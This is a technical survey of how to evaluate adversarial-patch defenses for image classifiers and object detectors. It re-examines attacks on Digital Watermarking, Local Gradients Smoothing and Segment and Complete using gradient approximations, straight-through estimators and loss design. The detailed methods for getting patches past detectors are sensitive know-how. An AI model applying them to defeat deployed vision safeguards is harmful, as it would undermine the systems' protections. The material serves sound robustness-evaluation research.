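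**Accuracy that rises with patch size is a sign of a weak attack.** A 60 × 60 patch can do anything a 42 × 42 patch can, because the attacker can copy the original image into the extra pixels. The best attack therefore does at least as well with the larger patch. A weak attack can do worse, because larger patches are often easier to detect, and a designer might mistake the resulting rise in accuracy for a strength of the detector.

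Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not cover every case of masked gradients. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) automated part of the search with six indicators that detect failures in the optimization, and gave a procedure for fixing each failure. They tested the indicators and fixes on more than 15 models.

### Thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked again

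By 2020, most new defenses came with an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences and substantially reduced the reported robustness of every one. Four of the papers contained no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks, but the other evaluations were generally more serious. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques and concluded that the problem was how researchers designed and ran their attacks. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

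Sometimes the attack had stopped too early. One defense trained several networks to make different mistakes, and its designers reported 48% accuracy after 10 attack steps. The table shows how accuracy changed as Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack.

| Change to the attack, added to those above | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, 10 steps | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
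| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| That attack repeated a few times | 0% |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps did not lower accuracy further, so a plot of accuracy against the number of steps would have levelled off at 10%. The attack had converged, but only to the best result that this kind of search could find. The Brendel & Bethge attack, which succeeded, starts from an image that is already misclassified and moves towards the original while staying misclassified.

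Other evaluations failed because the attacker maximized the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues say a loss should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always makes the attack stronger. Their example is a defense with one detector per class, each trained to reject manipulated images. An attacker had to make the classifier choose a wrong class and then satisfy only that class's detector. The designers' attack instead raised the scores of all the wrong-class detectors, which wasted effort on detectors the defense would never use. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, attacked the classifier and that class's detector, and kept the best result over all the classes. This reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

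The same mistake is easy to make with patch removal. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5, and the loss adds the downstream model's error on the unmasked image to a reward for lowering the detector's average score. A patch that strongly fools the downstream model but whose scores stay at 0.6 gets a high value and still fails, because the pipeline removes it. The reward can also push scores from 0.3 to 0.1, which doesn't help the attack. A better loss penalizes only the scores above the threshold, and success should be judged on the real pipeline.

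Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and adding complexity only when that fails, since a simple attack is easier to debug. One team had combined four loss terms, two of which needed BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues dropped that loss and generated a confidently misclassified image instead. They then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both of the defense's tests, which reduced accuracy to below 1%. They consider BPDA a last resort, to be used on functions that are already almost differentiable. An attacker can take a similar shortcut against a removal pipeline by lowering the detector's score directly, as the joint attack covered later does.

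They also warn against copying their attacks as templates, because someone can always build a weak defense that happens to stop a particular attack. Earlier tests with AutoAttack, a standard automated suite of attacks, included four of the same defenses. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two of them, which the hand-designed attacks broke completely.

### Planting an adversarial example

An evaluator can test an attack by giving it a problem known to have a solution. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) did this by replacing only the last layer of the defended network. For each clean image, they made slightly altered copies and a few copies altered as much as the rules allow, then trained the new layer to separate the two groups perfectly. This makes the strongly altered copies adversarial examples, so a good attack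 should find one. If random search with about the same number of tries also succeeds, the task is too easy.

The attacks used in eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke the defenses passed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. When an attack fails the test, the evaluation gives no reason to trust the defense, though the defense may still be robust.

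Defenses with a detector need two versions of the test, and an attack has to pass both. The regular test plants examples that the detector accepts. An attack might pass it while ignoring the detector, particularly if the detector rarely rejects anything in this artificial task. The inverted test therefore reverses the detector's decision, so that the attack must find an example that the detector would normally flag.

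All thirteen defenses dealt with small changes to the whole image, but the regular test could be adapted to patches. The evaluator would collect patches that the detector leaves unmasked, then retrain the last layer of the downstream model to give a different answer when one is present, keeping the detector and threshold the same. An attack that cannot find any of these patches has not shown it can get past the mask.

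### Checks specific to patch removal

The simplest check is to attack with a square in the fill colour. If the pipeline fills masked pixels with black, the attacker can submit a black square. As long as the detector leaves the rest of the image alone, the downstream model sees a black square whether or not the detector masks it, as it would with a perfect mask. Accuracy with a perfect mask is therefore a practical ceiling on robust accuracy. For PatchZero on aerial scenes, that ceiling is 87.8%. If a paper reports higher accuracy under attack than with a perfect mask, its attack was probably weaker than a black square.

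The blank square also works as a control for occlusion. A patch that covers the object may cause an error just by hiding it, so the evaluator should compare the optimized patch with a blank one in the same place. If both cause the same number of errors, optimization has not made the patch more effective. With an inpainting pipeline, the blank square and the perfect mask are both worth measuring because they can give different results. The detector may leave the square in place instead of passing it on for inpainting.

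The evaluator should also record the mask's recall, the share of patch pixels that the mask covers, together with the detector's scores throughout the attack. These help to locate the failure when accuracy stays high:

| Mask recall | Scores on the patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays near 100% | Barely change | The attack is not acting on the detector |
| Stays near 100% | Fall but remain above the threshold | The attack may need more steps or a better loss |
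| Drops sharply | Many below the threshold | The exposed pixels do not fool the downstream model |

The evaluator should measure the detector's recall on adaptive patches, because recall on non-adaptive patches is not a substitute. The evaluator should also count masked pixels outside the patch, since an attacker may succeed by making the detector erase the object in the image, such as a banana, even when the patch is covered.

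The evaluator should search over patch locations too. A 42 × 42 patch fits into a 299 × 299 image in 258 × 258 = 66,564 positions. Chiang and colleagues broke two early removal defenses with patches placed only in the corners, but surviving corner patches is a much weaker test of a defense than surviving a search over the whole image. Trying every sixteenth pixel in each direction leaves 289 positions, or 57,800 gradient steps per image for a 200-step attack. Running a short attack at every position and a long one only at the most promising positions takes less compute.

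Plots of accuracy against the number of steps and restarts help reveal attacks that stopped too early, as in the table above. For removal pipelines, however, a patch with zero gradient gives a flat line from the first step, which looks the same as an attack that has converged. Plotting how far the patch has moved from its starting point distinguishes the two.

Gradient-free search does not need the missing derivative, and Tramèr and colleagues found that it can match or beat gradient attacks when a defense masks gradients. But small changes to a masked patch are as uninformative as in the one-pixel example, so the search will probably do better if it makes large changes or starts from an unmasked patch and gradually makes it more harmful. The Brendel & Bethge attack similarly starts from an image that is already misclassified. Randomness also makes the search harder. The ME-Net paper reports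 that its defense withstood two gradient-free attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues note that both do poorly against randomized defenses.

The evaluator should also attack each component alone. With the detector switched off, the patch should defeat an ordinary downstream model almost every time. If it does not, the attack code may have a bug. The evaluator can also ignore the downstream model and test whether any patch gets past the detector. If both attacks succeed separately but the combined attack fails, the two goals may conflict, or the combined loss may be hard to optimize. Tramèr and colleagues ran such a test on ME-Net when they could not reduce its accuracy below 15%. They removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier alone, but could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. Training on randomly masked and reconstructed images had made the classifier moderately robust, so they concluded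 that a better attack on the whole defense was unlikely to lower accuracy much further.

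## Digital Watermarking and Local Gradients Smoothing, 2018 to 2020

Chiang and colleagues broke two early removal defenses, Digital Watermarking (DW) and Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS). DW finds the patch from the classifier's own gradients, and LGS finds it from the pixel values, so neither has a trained patch detector. Both papers reported high accuracy under attack, and the LGS paper also claimed that LGS resists BPDA.

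### Digital Watermarking

Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, treats a patch like a watermark that someone has stamped on a photograph. If a patch is strong enough to change the label, it dominates the classification, so the pixels with the most influence on the answer lie packed together on the patch. In an ordinary photograph the influential pixels are more scattered. DW uses this difference as follows:

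1. Run the classifier and note the label it predicts.
2. Compute a saliency map, which gives each pixel a value for its influence on that label. Hayes uses guided backpropagation, a backward pass that drops the signal at any unit where either the unit's input or the signal itself is negative.
3. Mark the pixels whose saliency is above a threshold.
4. Grow and shrink the marked regions to close small holes, discard regions smaller than a set area, and close the holes again.
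5. Set the remaining marked pixels to zero and classify the image again.

Hayes calls this removal pipeline, which uses a hard mask and a black fill, the blind defense. The non-blind version is given the patch's location and fills the hole from the surrounding pixels. On the classifier VGG-19, it restored the correct label for 99% of images with untargeted patches covering 2% of the area.

Hayes first tested the blind version of DW on 400 ImageNet images, using patches made against the undefended classifier. It corrected 98.0% of the images with LaVAN patches that covered 2% of the image and were designed to produce a chosen class with 90% confidence. For toaster stickers of the same size, it corrected 95.9%. With untargeted patches, it corrected only 63.0% of the images when the patch covered 2% of the area and 40.3% when it covered 5%. DW also lowered VGG-19's accuracy on clean images from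 74.2% to 65.4%, a relative drop of about 12%.

DW's result on untargeted patches was weak, possibly because an untargeted attack stops as soon as the label changes. The patch then succeeds by only a small margin and may not dominate the saliency map. Hayes notes that DW is better at stopping strong attacks than weak ones. An attacker who knows about DW would therefore want a patch that changes the label by a small margin, and the attacks in the main test did not look for one.

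Hayes also considered an attacker who runs the usual attack against the defended model. Once the patch exceeds the area threshold, the mask covers it completely and its gradient becomes zero, so the attacker has no information for optimizing it further. Hayes, however, took this failure as a sign that DW withstands attackers confined to a small region.

The paper's own bypass still changes 2% of the image's pixels, but scatters them over a larger bounding area so that they never form a dense region. DW corrected 91.2% of the images when the bounding area was 5% of the image, 73.3% at 10%, 29.9% at 25% and 4.6% when the pixels could be anywhere. The attacker did not know settings such as the area threshold and had to estimate them.

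This bypass is less relevant to patches than it looks. An attacker limited to a 2% patch can't scatter pixels over a quarter of the image, and one allowed a 25% patch could simply fill the whole square. Solid 25% patches, again aimed at a chosen class at 90% confidence, reduced DW's correction rate to 15.3%, lower than the rate with scattered pixels. The paper therefore left open whether a compact 2% patch could get through if the attacker had a usable gradient.

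### Local Gradients Smoothing

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, start from the observation that optimized patches are noisy, with sharp changes from one pixel to the next. They measure this with the image gradient, which is the rate at which pixel values change across the picture. It has nothing to do with the gradient of the loss. For horizontal and vertical directions a and b, its size at a pixel is

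‖∇x‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²)

LGS rescales this to run from 0 to 1 over the whole image:

g = (‖∇x‖ − min) / (max − min)

It then cuts the map g into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels. If the mean of g in a block is above 0.1, the block keeps its values, and otherwise LGS sets them to zero. Call the reassembled map ḡ. The cleaned image is

x′ = x · (1 − clip(λḡ, 0, 1))

where λ is a smoothing factor, 2.3 in the strongest setting. Smooth parts of the picture pass through unchanged, while noisy parts become darker.

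In the notation used so far, LGS has a black fill and a soft mask M = clip(λḡ, 0, 1), which can take any value between 0 and 1. At λ = 2.3, a pixel turns fully black only if its g is at least 1/2.3 ≈ 0.43. In a block whose mean g is just above 0.1, the mask averages at most about 0.23, so most of the block's content still reaches the classifier.

Naseer and colleagues attacked the Inception v3 classifier on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They placed LaVAN patches at random positions along the border and ran up to 1,000 iterations per image. The table gives accuracy when the attack does not account for the defense.

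| Defense | No attack | 42 × 42 | 52 × 52 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61% | 11.00% | 2.79% | 0.78% |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.05% | 70.90% | 69.84% | 69.37% |
| DW | 52.77% | 67.70% | 66.19% | 64.57% |

DW's accuracy is about 15 points higher with a 42 × 42 patch than without one. No competent attacker would produce this result, since leaving the image unchanged already lowers accuracy to 52.77%. Chiang and colleagues saw the same effect on CIFAR-10, where a model with DW scored 45.3% on clean images and 59.3% under 5 × 5 patches. They explain that DW removes the patch if there is a conspicuous one, and otherwise removes part of the object. A patch made without regard to DW therefore helps the classifier by drawing the mask away from the object.

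### The original BPDA test of LGS

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS against an attack designed for defenses of this kind. They took 1,000 random ImageNet images and optimized a 42 × 42 patch against each defense, using the same target class, location and number of iterations. The attack ignored the defense in the backward pass, so it was BPDA with the identity function in place of the whole defense.

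Without a defense, the attack succeeded on 88% of images. It succeeded on 83% with reduced colour depth, 78.1% with total variance minimization (a form of denoising), 75% with a median filter and 73.3% with JPEG compression, but on only 25.6% with DW and 18% with LGS. Naseer and colleagues concluded that LGS was by far the most resistant to BPDA, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats this claim.

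BPDA's low success rate against LGS does not show that LGS is robust to other attacks. Naseer and colleagues note that BPDA relies on the transformed image looking like the original, and LGS breaks that condition in the patch region, where it pushes noisy pixels towards black. They attribute the low success rate to LGS suppressing the noise, which restricts the space BPDA can explore. But this is an obstacle for only one attack, and patches that survive the smoothing may still exist.

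The paper also measured success narrowly, counting an attack as successful only if it changed the label to a randomly chosen target class. An image misclassified as any other class counted as a success for the defense, so an 18% attack success rate doesn't mean 82% accuracy.

The DW result is even harder to interpret. According to the text, DW was given the mask location, but according to the table's caption, it ran blind. If DW knew the location and filled the masked area from the surrounding pixels, the patch could not have affected the output, and there was nothing for BPDA to attack.

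### The re-test by Chiang and colleagues

Chiang and colleagues used the same classifiers as the original papers, VGG-19 for DW and Inception v3 for LGS. They attacked with the iterative fast gradient sign method, which takes repeated signed gradient steps much like PGD. They allowed patches only in the corners of the image and counted any wrong label as a success. They used the identity in the backward pass for DW, but backpropagated through the smoothing formula itself for LGS.

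| Defense | Attack | 42 × 42 | 52 × 52 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | Ignores the defense | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS | Backpropagates through the smoothing | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| DW | Ignores the defense | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| DW | BPDA with the identity | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The rows where the attack ignores the defense roughly reproduce the original claims, so the collapse in the other rows probably isn't due to a badly built copy of either defense. The figures are not directly comparable with those of Naseer and colleagues, because the 78% is higher than the 75.61% that Inception v3 scored in their test with no attack and no defense, so the images must have differed in some way. Even so, 14%, 5% and 3% are close to the 11.00%, 2.79% and 0.78% that Naseer and colleagues measured for the undefended classifier, so LGS had added a few points at most.

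Chiang and colleagues also attacked small classifiers with patches that could be anywhere in the image. They used 400 images from each dataset and averaged the results over three models. On CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 patches, classifiers with LGS had 22.1% accuracy when the attack left out LGS and 0.5% when the attack included it, compared with 0.4% for undefended classifiers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 2 × 2 patches reduced accuracy to 80.1% without a defense and 60.7% with LGS, so LGS made the classifiers easier to attack. This is possibly because LGS divides by the largest gradient in the image, so a patch that changes this maximum changes the smoothing everywhere, including on the digit.

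Chiang and colleagues found that both defenses depended heavily on settings the original papers gave no method for choosing, so they had to tune these settings by trial and error. They left out the cases in which a defense failed even against the weaker attack.

### Why the identity worked against DW

The attack probably succeeds against DW because the mask often fails to cover the whole patch. When the mask does cover it, the identity gives the attacker almost no useful gradient. At the start of an attack, the patch has little influence, so the saliency map highlights the object and the mask falls there. The patch is then exposed, so the identity gives a usable gradient and the attack can improve the patch while DW hides the evidence for the right answer. If the patch grows strong enough to attract the mask, the attacker can go back to the best earlier version. The untargeted patches in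 Hayes's test support this explanation, since 37% of them escaped correction without any knowledge of the defense.

On CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 patches, the identity attack reduced DW's accuracy to 15.6%, compared with 0.4% for the undefended classifier. The difference may reflect real protection or only the limits of the identity approximation. A better attack is harder to build for DW than for a pipeline with a trained detector, because DW's score is already a gradient. VGG-19 consists of linear layers, ReLUs, and max-pooling, so up to its final softmax it is linear within small regions of inputs, and the saliency of a class score before the softmax is constant in each region. The derivative of the saliency is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a straight-through estimator at the threshold would multiply by that zero. The attacker would first have to replace the ReLUs and max-pooling with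 smooth functions, at least in the backward pass.

### Why partial gradients were enough against LGS

In LGS, the clipping and the test of each block against 0.1 lack useful derivatives. Chiang and colleagues report that the smoothing operator still supplied enough gradient information. The formula shows why, since it has three cases for a pixel if we ignore the pixel's effect on its neighbours.

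- If every block containing the pixel falls below the threshold, x′ = x and the derivative is 1.
- If LGS keeps the pixel's gradient value and λg is below 1, the derivative is (1 − λg) − λx · dg/dx.
- If LGS keeps the value and λg is 1 or more, the pixel is black and the derivative is 0.

The middle case has both a direct term and a mask term, and neither needs a stand-in.

Suppose a pixel with x = 0.8 is next to a pixel with value 0.5. If, for simplicity, g is the difference between the two and the block stays above the threshold throughout, then λg = 2.3 × 0.3 = 0.69 and x′ = 0.8 × 0.31 ≈ 0.25. The derivative of x′ with respect to x is 0.31 − 2.3 × 0.8 = −1.53, so an attacker who wants to maximize x′ should darken the pixel. Lowering x in steps of 0.1 raises x′ from 0.25 to 0.38, 0.46 and finally 0.50, when the pixel matches its neighbour and LGS no longer dims it.

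The identity gives a derivative of +1 instead, so the attacker brightens the pixel to 0.9, where x′ falls to 0.07, and then to 1.0, where x′ is 0. Across a whole patch, the identity's saturated colours tend to put black next to white, which is the kind of pattern LGS suppresses most. The 18% success rate in the original BPDA test may therefore reflect the direction in which the identity pushed the patch more than a lack of effective patches.

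The block test does little to hinder the attacker. It determines whether LGS dims a block, and the smoothing formula determines by how much. LGS stops dimming a block when its mean falls below 0.1, and the gradient contains no information about this jump. But making neighbouring pixels more alike reduces the dimming and also lowers the block's mean, so an attack that follows the smoothing gradient will often move towards the threshold anyway.

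Clipping is a more serious obstacle. In the example, any x above about 0.93 gives a fully black pixel and a zero gradient, so an attack that starts there can't update the pixel. Starting from a smoother patch avoids this. *Detection Defenses* (2023) addresses the problem more directly in an attack on LGS for optical flow, the estimation of how each part of a scene moves between two video frames. The attack extends the one by Chiang and colleagues, and the paper lists block filtering and clipping as the steps in LGS without usable gradients. To guide the patch where no gradient is available, the attack adds a penalty on the patch's image gradient. In the one-pixel example, this penalty would lower the pixel from 1.0 until the smoothing step gave a usable gradient.

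### Later tests disagree about LGS

Other researchers have since attacked LGS, with very different results. The table compares scores under attacks that ignore LGS and attacks that take it into account. Liu and colleagues report mAP, and the others report accuracy.

| Test | Backward pass through LGS | Attack ignores LGS | Attack includes LGS | No defense, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | Gradient of the smoothing | 22.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
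| Liu and colleagues, COCO, 100 × 100 | Identity | 35.2% | 15.9% | 14.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, xView, 75 × 75 | Identity | 10.9% | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| Traffic signs, sticker attack, 5% of the image | Unspecified | 82.4% | 77.4% | 4.4% |
| Traffic signs, LaVAN, 5% of the image | Unspecified | 85.3% | 68.5% | 8.8% |

Liu and colleagues compared Segment and Complete with LGS. Under the identity attack on COCO, LGS scored within about 1 to 2.5 points of the undefended object detector at all three patch sizes. On xView, a set of overhead images, it scored below the undefended detector at two of the three sizes. LGS also lowered mAP on clean COCO images from 49.0% to 42.7%. *RADAP* (2023), which proposes a defense for face recognition, also used the identity attack against LGS and found its protection weak.

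In *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, Chen and Wei (2023) compared DW and LGS with their own inpainting defense on traffic signs. They attacked a ResNet-50 classifier on 800 images with patches covering 5% of the image area. DW failed, as it had for Chiang and colleagues, with 5.0% accuracy under Brown and colleagues' sticker attack and 15.0% under LaVAN, both combined with BPDA. Accuracy with LGS was 77.4% and 68.5%, respectively.

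Chen and Wei's figure of about a seven-point loss for LGS holds only for the sticker attack, where accuracy was 83.6% under patches shared across all images and 82.4% under patches made for each image. Under LaVAN, LGS fell from 85.3% to 68.5%, a loss of nearly 17 points. The BPDA test probably used per-image patches, since its patches reduced the undefended classifier to below 9%, whereas the shared patches had left it at 45% or more. The table above therefore uses the per-image figures for comparison.

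The choice of substitute could explain much of the gap. Chen and Wei don't specify which one they used for LGS. If they used the identity for the whole defense, their attack had the same weakness as the original test by Naseer and colleagues. That would also explain why the same method broke DW, for which the identity is good enough, but mostly failed against LGS. The gradient of the smoothing would have steered the attack toward smoother patches, which get through.

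But the substitute can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues used the identity and LGS gave almost no protection. Three differences in the set-up may have made their attack easier:

- **The goal.** Their attack only had to raise the object detector's loss. Naseer and colleagues required a particular wrong class, and Chen and Wei also describe their patches as targeted. A dimmed patch may still carry enough signal to disturb a prediction without carrying enough to produce a chosen one.
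- **The block size.** Liu and colleagues ran LGS with blocks of 30 × 30 pixels, which have four times the area of the original blocks. A large block at the edge of a patch includes more of the smooth surroundings, which can bring its mean below 0.1 and leave a strip of the patch untouched.
- **The downstream model.** They attacked an object detector, and detectors use context from across the image, so a few exposed pixels can do damage far from the patch.

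The traffic-sign results are also evidence that the sticker attack missed more effective patches that were available to it. The sticker attack and LaVAN used patches of the same area and differ mainly in their loss functions, yet LGS kept 77.4% accuracy against the sticker attack and only 68.5% against LaVAN. The share of images classified correctly under both attacks can therefore be no higher than 68.5%.

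An attacker doesn't always need the gradient through LGS. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) chose the location and content of a patch together, without access to the target model's internals. The attack's success rate against the face recognition model FaceNet fell by only about 1 point with LGS in place. The paper suggests that defenses such as LGS failed to locate the patches accurately, so they could not remove them.

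The missing experiment on the traffic-sign classifier would use an attack that backpropagates through the smoothing, starts from several smooth patches, adds the smoothness penalty and counts any wrong label as a success. In the ImageNet test by Chiang and colleagues, taking the smoothing into account made the attack 64 points more effective on the smallest patch. If accuracy with LGS stayed near 70% on traffic signs under this attack, that would be the first good evidence that LGS protects a classifier against an attacker who knows about it.

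## Segment and Complete under straight-through attacks

Segment and Complete (SAC), which Liu and colleagues built to protect object detectors, finds patches with a trained network instead of the fixed rules used by DW and LGS. They also attacked their own defense more carefully than the designers of DW and LGS had. They put straight-through estimators at the thresholds in the pipeline, tried two refinements, and still measured 44.0% mAP on COCO under 100 × 100 patches, compared with 49.0% on clean images. How strongly this result supports SAC's robustness depends on whether the gradient that reached the patch was useful for optimizing it.

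### From scores to a completed mask

SAC's patch detector is a U-Net, a segmentation network that outputs one score per pixel. Liu and colleagues trained it in two stages. In the first, they attacked the undefended object detector to make 55,000 images with 100 × 100 patches, then trained the U-Net to mark the patch pixels. They replaced each image with its clean version 30% of the time so that the network would also learn not to mark pixels in clean images.

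The next stage, self adversarial training, attacks the U-Net. PGD searches for a patch that makes the U-Net's scores as wrong as possible, using 200 steps of size 0.01, and the U-Net then trains on the attacked images. Attacked images carry 70% of the weight in the training loss and clean images 30%. The object detector isn't used, so the patches don't have to fool it. One pass through the COCO training images took about eight hours on ten GPUs.

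At test time, SAC builds a raw mask from every pixel whose score is above 0.5. An attacker may be able to make this mask miss parts of the patch, so SAC repairs it through shape completion. This step assumes that the patch is a square and treats every s × s square in the image as a candidate. For each candidate, SAC counts the pixels at which the square and the raw mask disagree (the Hamming distance). It accepts the candidate if this distance is at most γs², where γ is a tolerance below 1. The completed mask consists of all the accepted squares.

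If the side s is unknown, SAC repeats this for several sizes (25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels for COCO) and combines the masks. It then sets the covered pixels to zero. The computation is fast because SAC can count the marked pixels in any square with four lookups in a table of running totals.

### The covering guarantee and the search over γ

If the raw mask differs from the true patch mask in at most γs² pixels, shape completion is guaranteed to produce a mask that covers the whole patch, because the true patch is one of the candidate squares and SAC accepts it. The completed mask is also the smallest one with this guarantee, since any accepted square might be the patch.

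The guarantee holds only if the patch is a square of one of the listed sizes and the raw mask is close enough to the true mask. It doesn't limit how far an attacker can push the raw mask from the true one, so it is not a certificate of robustness like those of Chiang and colleagues.

The distance has a convenient form. Let I be the number of marked pixels inside a candidate and O the number outside it. The candidate misses s² − I of its own pixels and leaves out O marked ones, so the distance is s² − I + O. SAC therefore accepts the candidate when

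I − O ≥ (1 − γ)s²

A low γ may accept nothing, and a high one blacks out far too much of the image. SAC therefore starts with a low γ and raises it until something passes, following γₜ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.7ᵗ⁻¹ for up to 15 tries. If nothing passes, SAC treats the image as having no patch.

| Try | γ | I − O needed, as a share of s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 44% |
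| 5 | 0.78 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 3.6% |
| 15 | 0.99 | 0.6% |

Suppose the U-Net marks 60% of a 100 × 100 patch, spread evenly, and nothing elsewhere. SAC accepts the true square on the third try and covers all of it. By the fifteenth try, about 60 scattered marked pixels out of the patch's 10,000 are enough. An attacker therefore has to lower nearly all of the U-Net's scores on the patch to keep SAC from covering it.

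However, the search stops at the first γ that accepts any candidate, so the γ in the guarantee is whatever value the search reached. If the U-Net marks one solid 50 × 50 block of a 100 × 100 patch and misses the rest, the block matches a 50 × 50 candidate perfectly, so SAC accepts it at γ = 0.10 and the search ends. The completed mask extends at most two pixels past the block, which leaves about 70% of the patch visible. The guarantee doesn't apply, because the raw mask differs from the true one by 7,500 pixels and the tolerance is 1,000.

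An attacker could try to build such a decoy. The rest of the patch would still have to score below 0.5 and fool the object detector, but up to 250 pixels outside the block could be marked without changing the outcome. Without the decoy, about 60 marked pixels would be enough to reveal the patch.

### Five steps without a gradient, and three attacks

Five steps in SAC have no useful derivative: thresholding the scores, testing each candidate against γ, testing whether any accepted candidate covers a pixel, combining the different sizes, and searching over γ. The fill does not block the gradient because it is a multiplication. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of passing a gradient through SAC.

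| Step | Plain STE attack | γ-search attack | Log-sum-exp attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.5 | STE | STE | STE |
| Candidate within γ | STE | STE | STE |
| Any accepted candidate covers the pixel | STE | STE | Log-sum-exp, also in the forward pass |
| Combination of sizes | STE | STE | STE |
| Search over γ | No gradient | STE | No gradient |

The plain STE attack treats the γ at which the search stopped as a constant. The γ-search attack rewrites the search as a chain of conditions. At each step, it takes the mask at the current γ and, if that mask is smaller than the smallest possible patch, adds the result for the next γ. The attack also uses an STE for this threshold.

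The log-sum-exp attack came from Liu and colleagues' concern that using an STE for SAC's coverage test would drown out the gradient to the few squares responsible for the mask. SAC counts the accepted candidates that cover a pixel and masks the pixel if the count is at least 1. A pixel away from the image border lies in s² candidates, or 10,000 when s is 100, and SAC usually accepts very few of them. An STE at this threshold passes the gradient through the count to all 10,000 candidates.

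The formulas suggest they had reason to worry. Assume one known size s. Under the STE, a candidate's value rises by 1/s² for each marked pixel inside it and falls by 1/s² for each one outside. Of the s² candidates covering pixel i, exactly (s − a)(s − b) also contain a pixel p that lies a columns and b rows away. Marking p therefore changes the STE's estimate of the mask at i by

2(1 − a/s)(1 − b/s) − 1

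and by −1 if p is more than s away in either direction. The expression contains neither γ nor any information about which candidates SAC accepted.

For s = 100, the slope is 1 at pixel i, 0 at a pixel 50 columns away in the same row, and −0.5 at a pixel 50 columns and 50 rows away. An attacker who follows this gradient to expose pixel i therefore lowers the scores nearby and raises them farther away. Raising scores outside the patch helps the attacker, since stray marks count against the true square. But many of the distant pixels lie in the patch, and marking those helps SAC accept that square. If exposing every patch pixel were worth the same to the attacker, the average slope would be about 0.13 at the centre of the patch and −0.5 at the corners. The attack would then try to lower the scores at the centre and raise them at the corners.

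A maximum would avoid this. "At least one accepted candidate" means the same as "the maximum over the candidates is 1", and the gradient of a maximum goes only to accepted candidates. But the running totals that make SAC fast can produce sums and not maxima, so Liu and colleagues used a smooth stand-in that a sum can produce:

log(Σ exp(C·m)) / C

where m is 1 for an accepted candidate and 0 for any other, the sum runs over the candidates covering the pixel, and C = 10 log 100 ≈ 46. With one accepted candidate the value is about 1. With none it is meant to be near 0, and for s = 100 it works out at 0.2. Almost all the gradient goes to accepted candidates whenever there are any.

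### Why the refinements did worse

Liu and colleagues compared the attacks on 200 xView images, using 48 combinations of γ-search settings at each of three patch sizes, for 144 comparisons. The γ-search attack beat the plain STE attack in 8 of them, by at most 0.9 points of mAP. The log-sum-exp attack beat it in 3, by at most 0.3 points.

| Patch | γ-search attack compared with plain STE | Log-sum-exp attack compared with plain STE |
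|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 0.4 points weaker | 1.3 points weaker |
| 75 × 75 | 1.1 points weaker | 2.7 points weaker |
| 100 × 100 | 0.2 points stronger | 1.1 points weaker |

Liu and colleagues think the log-sum-exp attack did worse because its stand-in is inexact, so the attacker optimizes against a slightly different defense. That fits Athalye and colleagues' earlier finding that a stand-in often has to stay out of the forward pass. The natural fix is to keep the exact count in the forward pass and use the log-sum-exp weights only in the backward pass, but Liu and colleagues report no such test. Rounding may have hurt too. With this C, an accepted candidate adds 10²⁰ to the running totals and a rejected one adds 1. Even double-precision numbers hold only about 16 digits, so adding 1 to a total of 10²⁰ leaves it unchanged.

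They give no explanation for the γ-search attack, but the chain of conditions suggests one. Once the search has stopped, the STE still computes gradients as if enlarging the current mask would help cancel the next, larger one, although the real pipeline never adds that larger mask. The gradient therefore includes a push to grow the mask, which is usually the opposite of what the attacker needs. In the decoy example the same push would be useful, because an early mask in the wrong place ends the search. This attack is the only one that could in principle find the decoy, but its gradient is misleading in ordinary cases.

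With the chosen settings, the plain STE attack and the γ-search attack nearly tied, and differences below a point on 200 images could easily be noise. The strongest of the three attacks could also still be weak. Liu and colleagues chose it by average score, but an attacker could run all three on every image and keep whichever patch raises the loss most.

The settings of the γ search also came from a grid search on the same 200 images under adaptive attack. Across the 48 combinations, mAP with 100 × 100 patches ranged from 12.1% to 17.9%, and the chosen combination scored 17.5%. Choosing settings this way favors real robustness, but it also favors any setting that happens to weaken the attack by spoiling its gradient.

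### The main results

For the main test, Liu and colleagues evaluated a protected Faster R-CNN object detector on 1,000 images each from COCO and xView. The attacker optimized a separate patch for each image, using 200 steps of size 0.01 to raise the detector's total loss. Each patch had a random location and could take any pixel values. They ran the test with three sets of random locations and averaged the results. All figures in the table are mAP.

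| Dataset (clean mAP) | Patch | No defense | SAC, attack ignores it | SAC, plain STE attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (49.0%) | 75 × 75 | 19.8% | 45.7% | 43.6% |
| COCO | 100 × 100 | 14.4% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| COCO | 125 × 125 | 9.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| xView (27.2%) | 50 × 50 | 8.4% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| xView | 75 × 75 | 7.1% | 23.6% | 23.0% |
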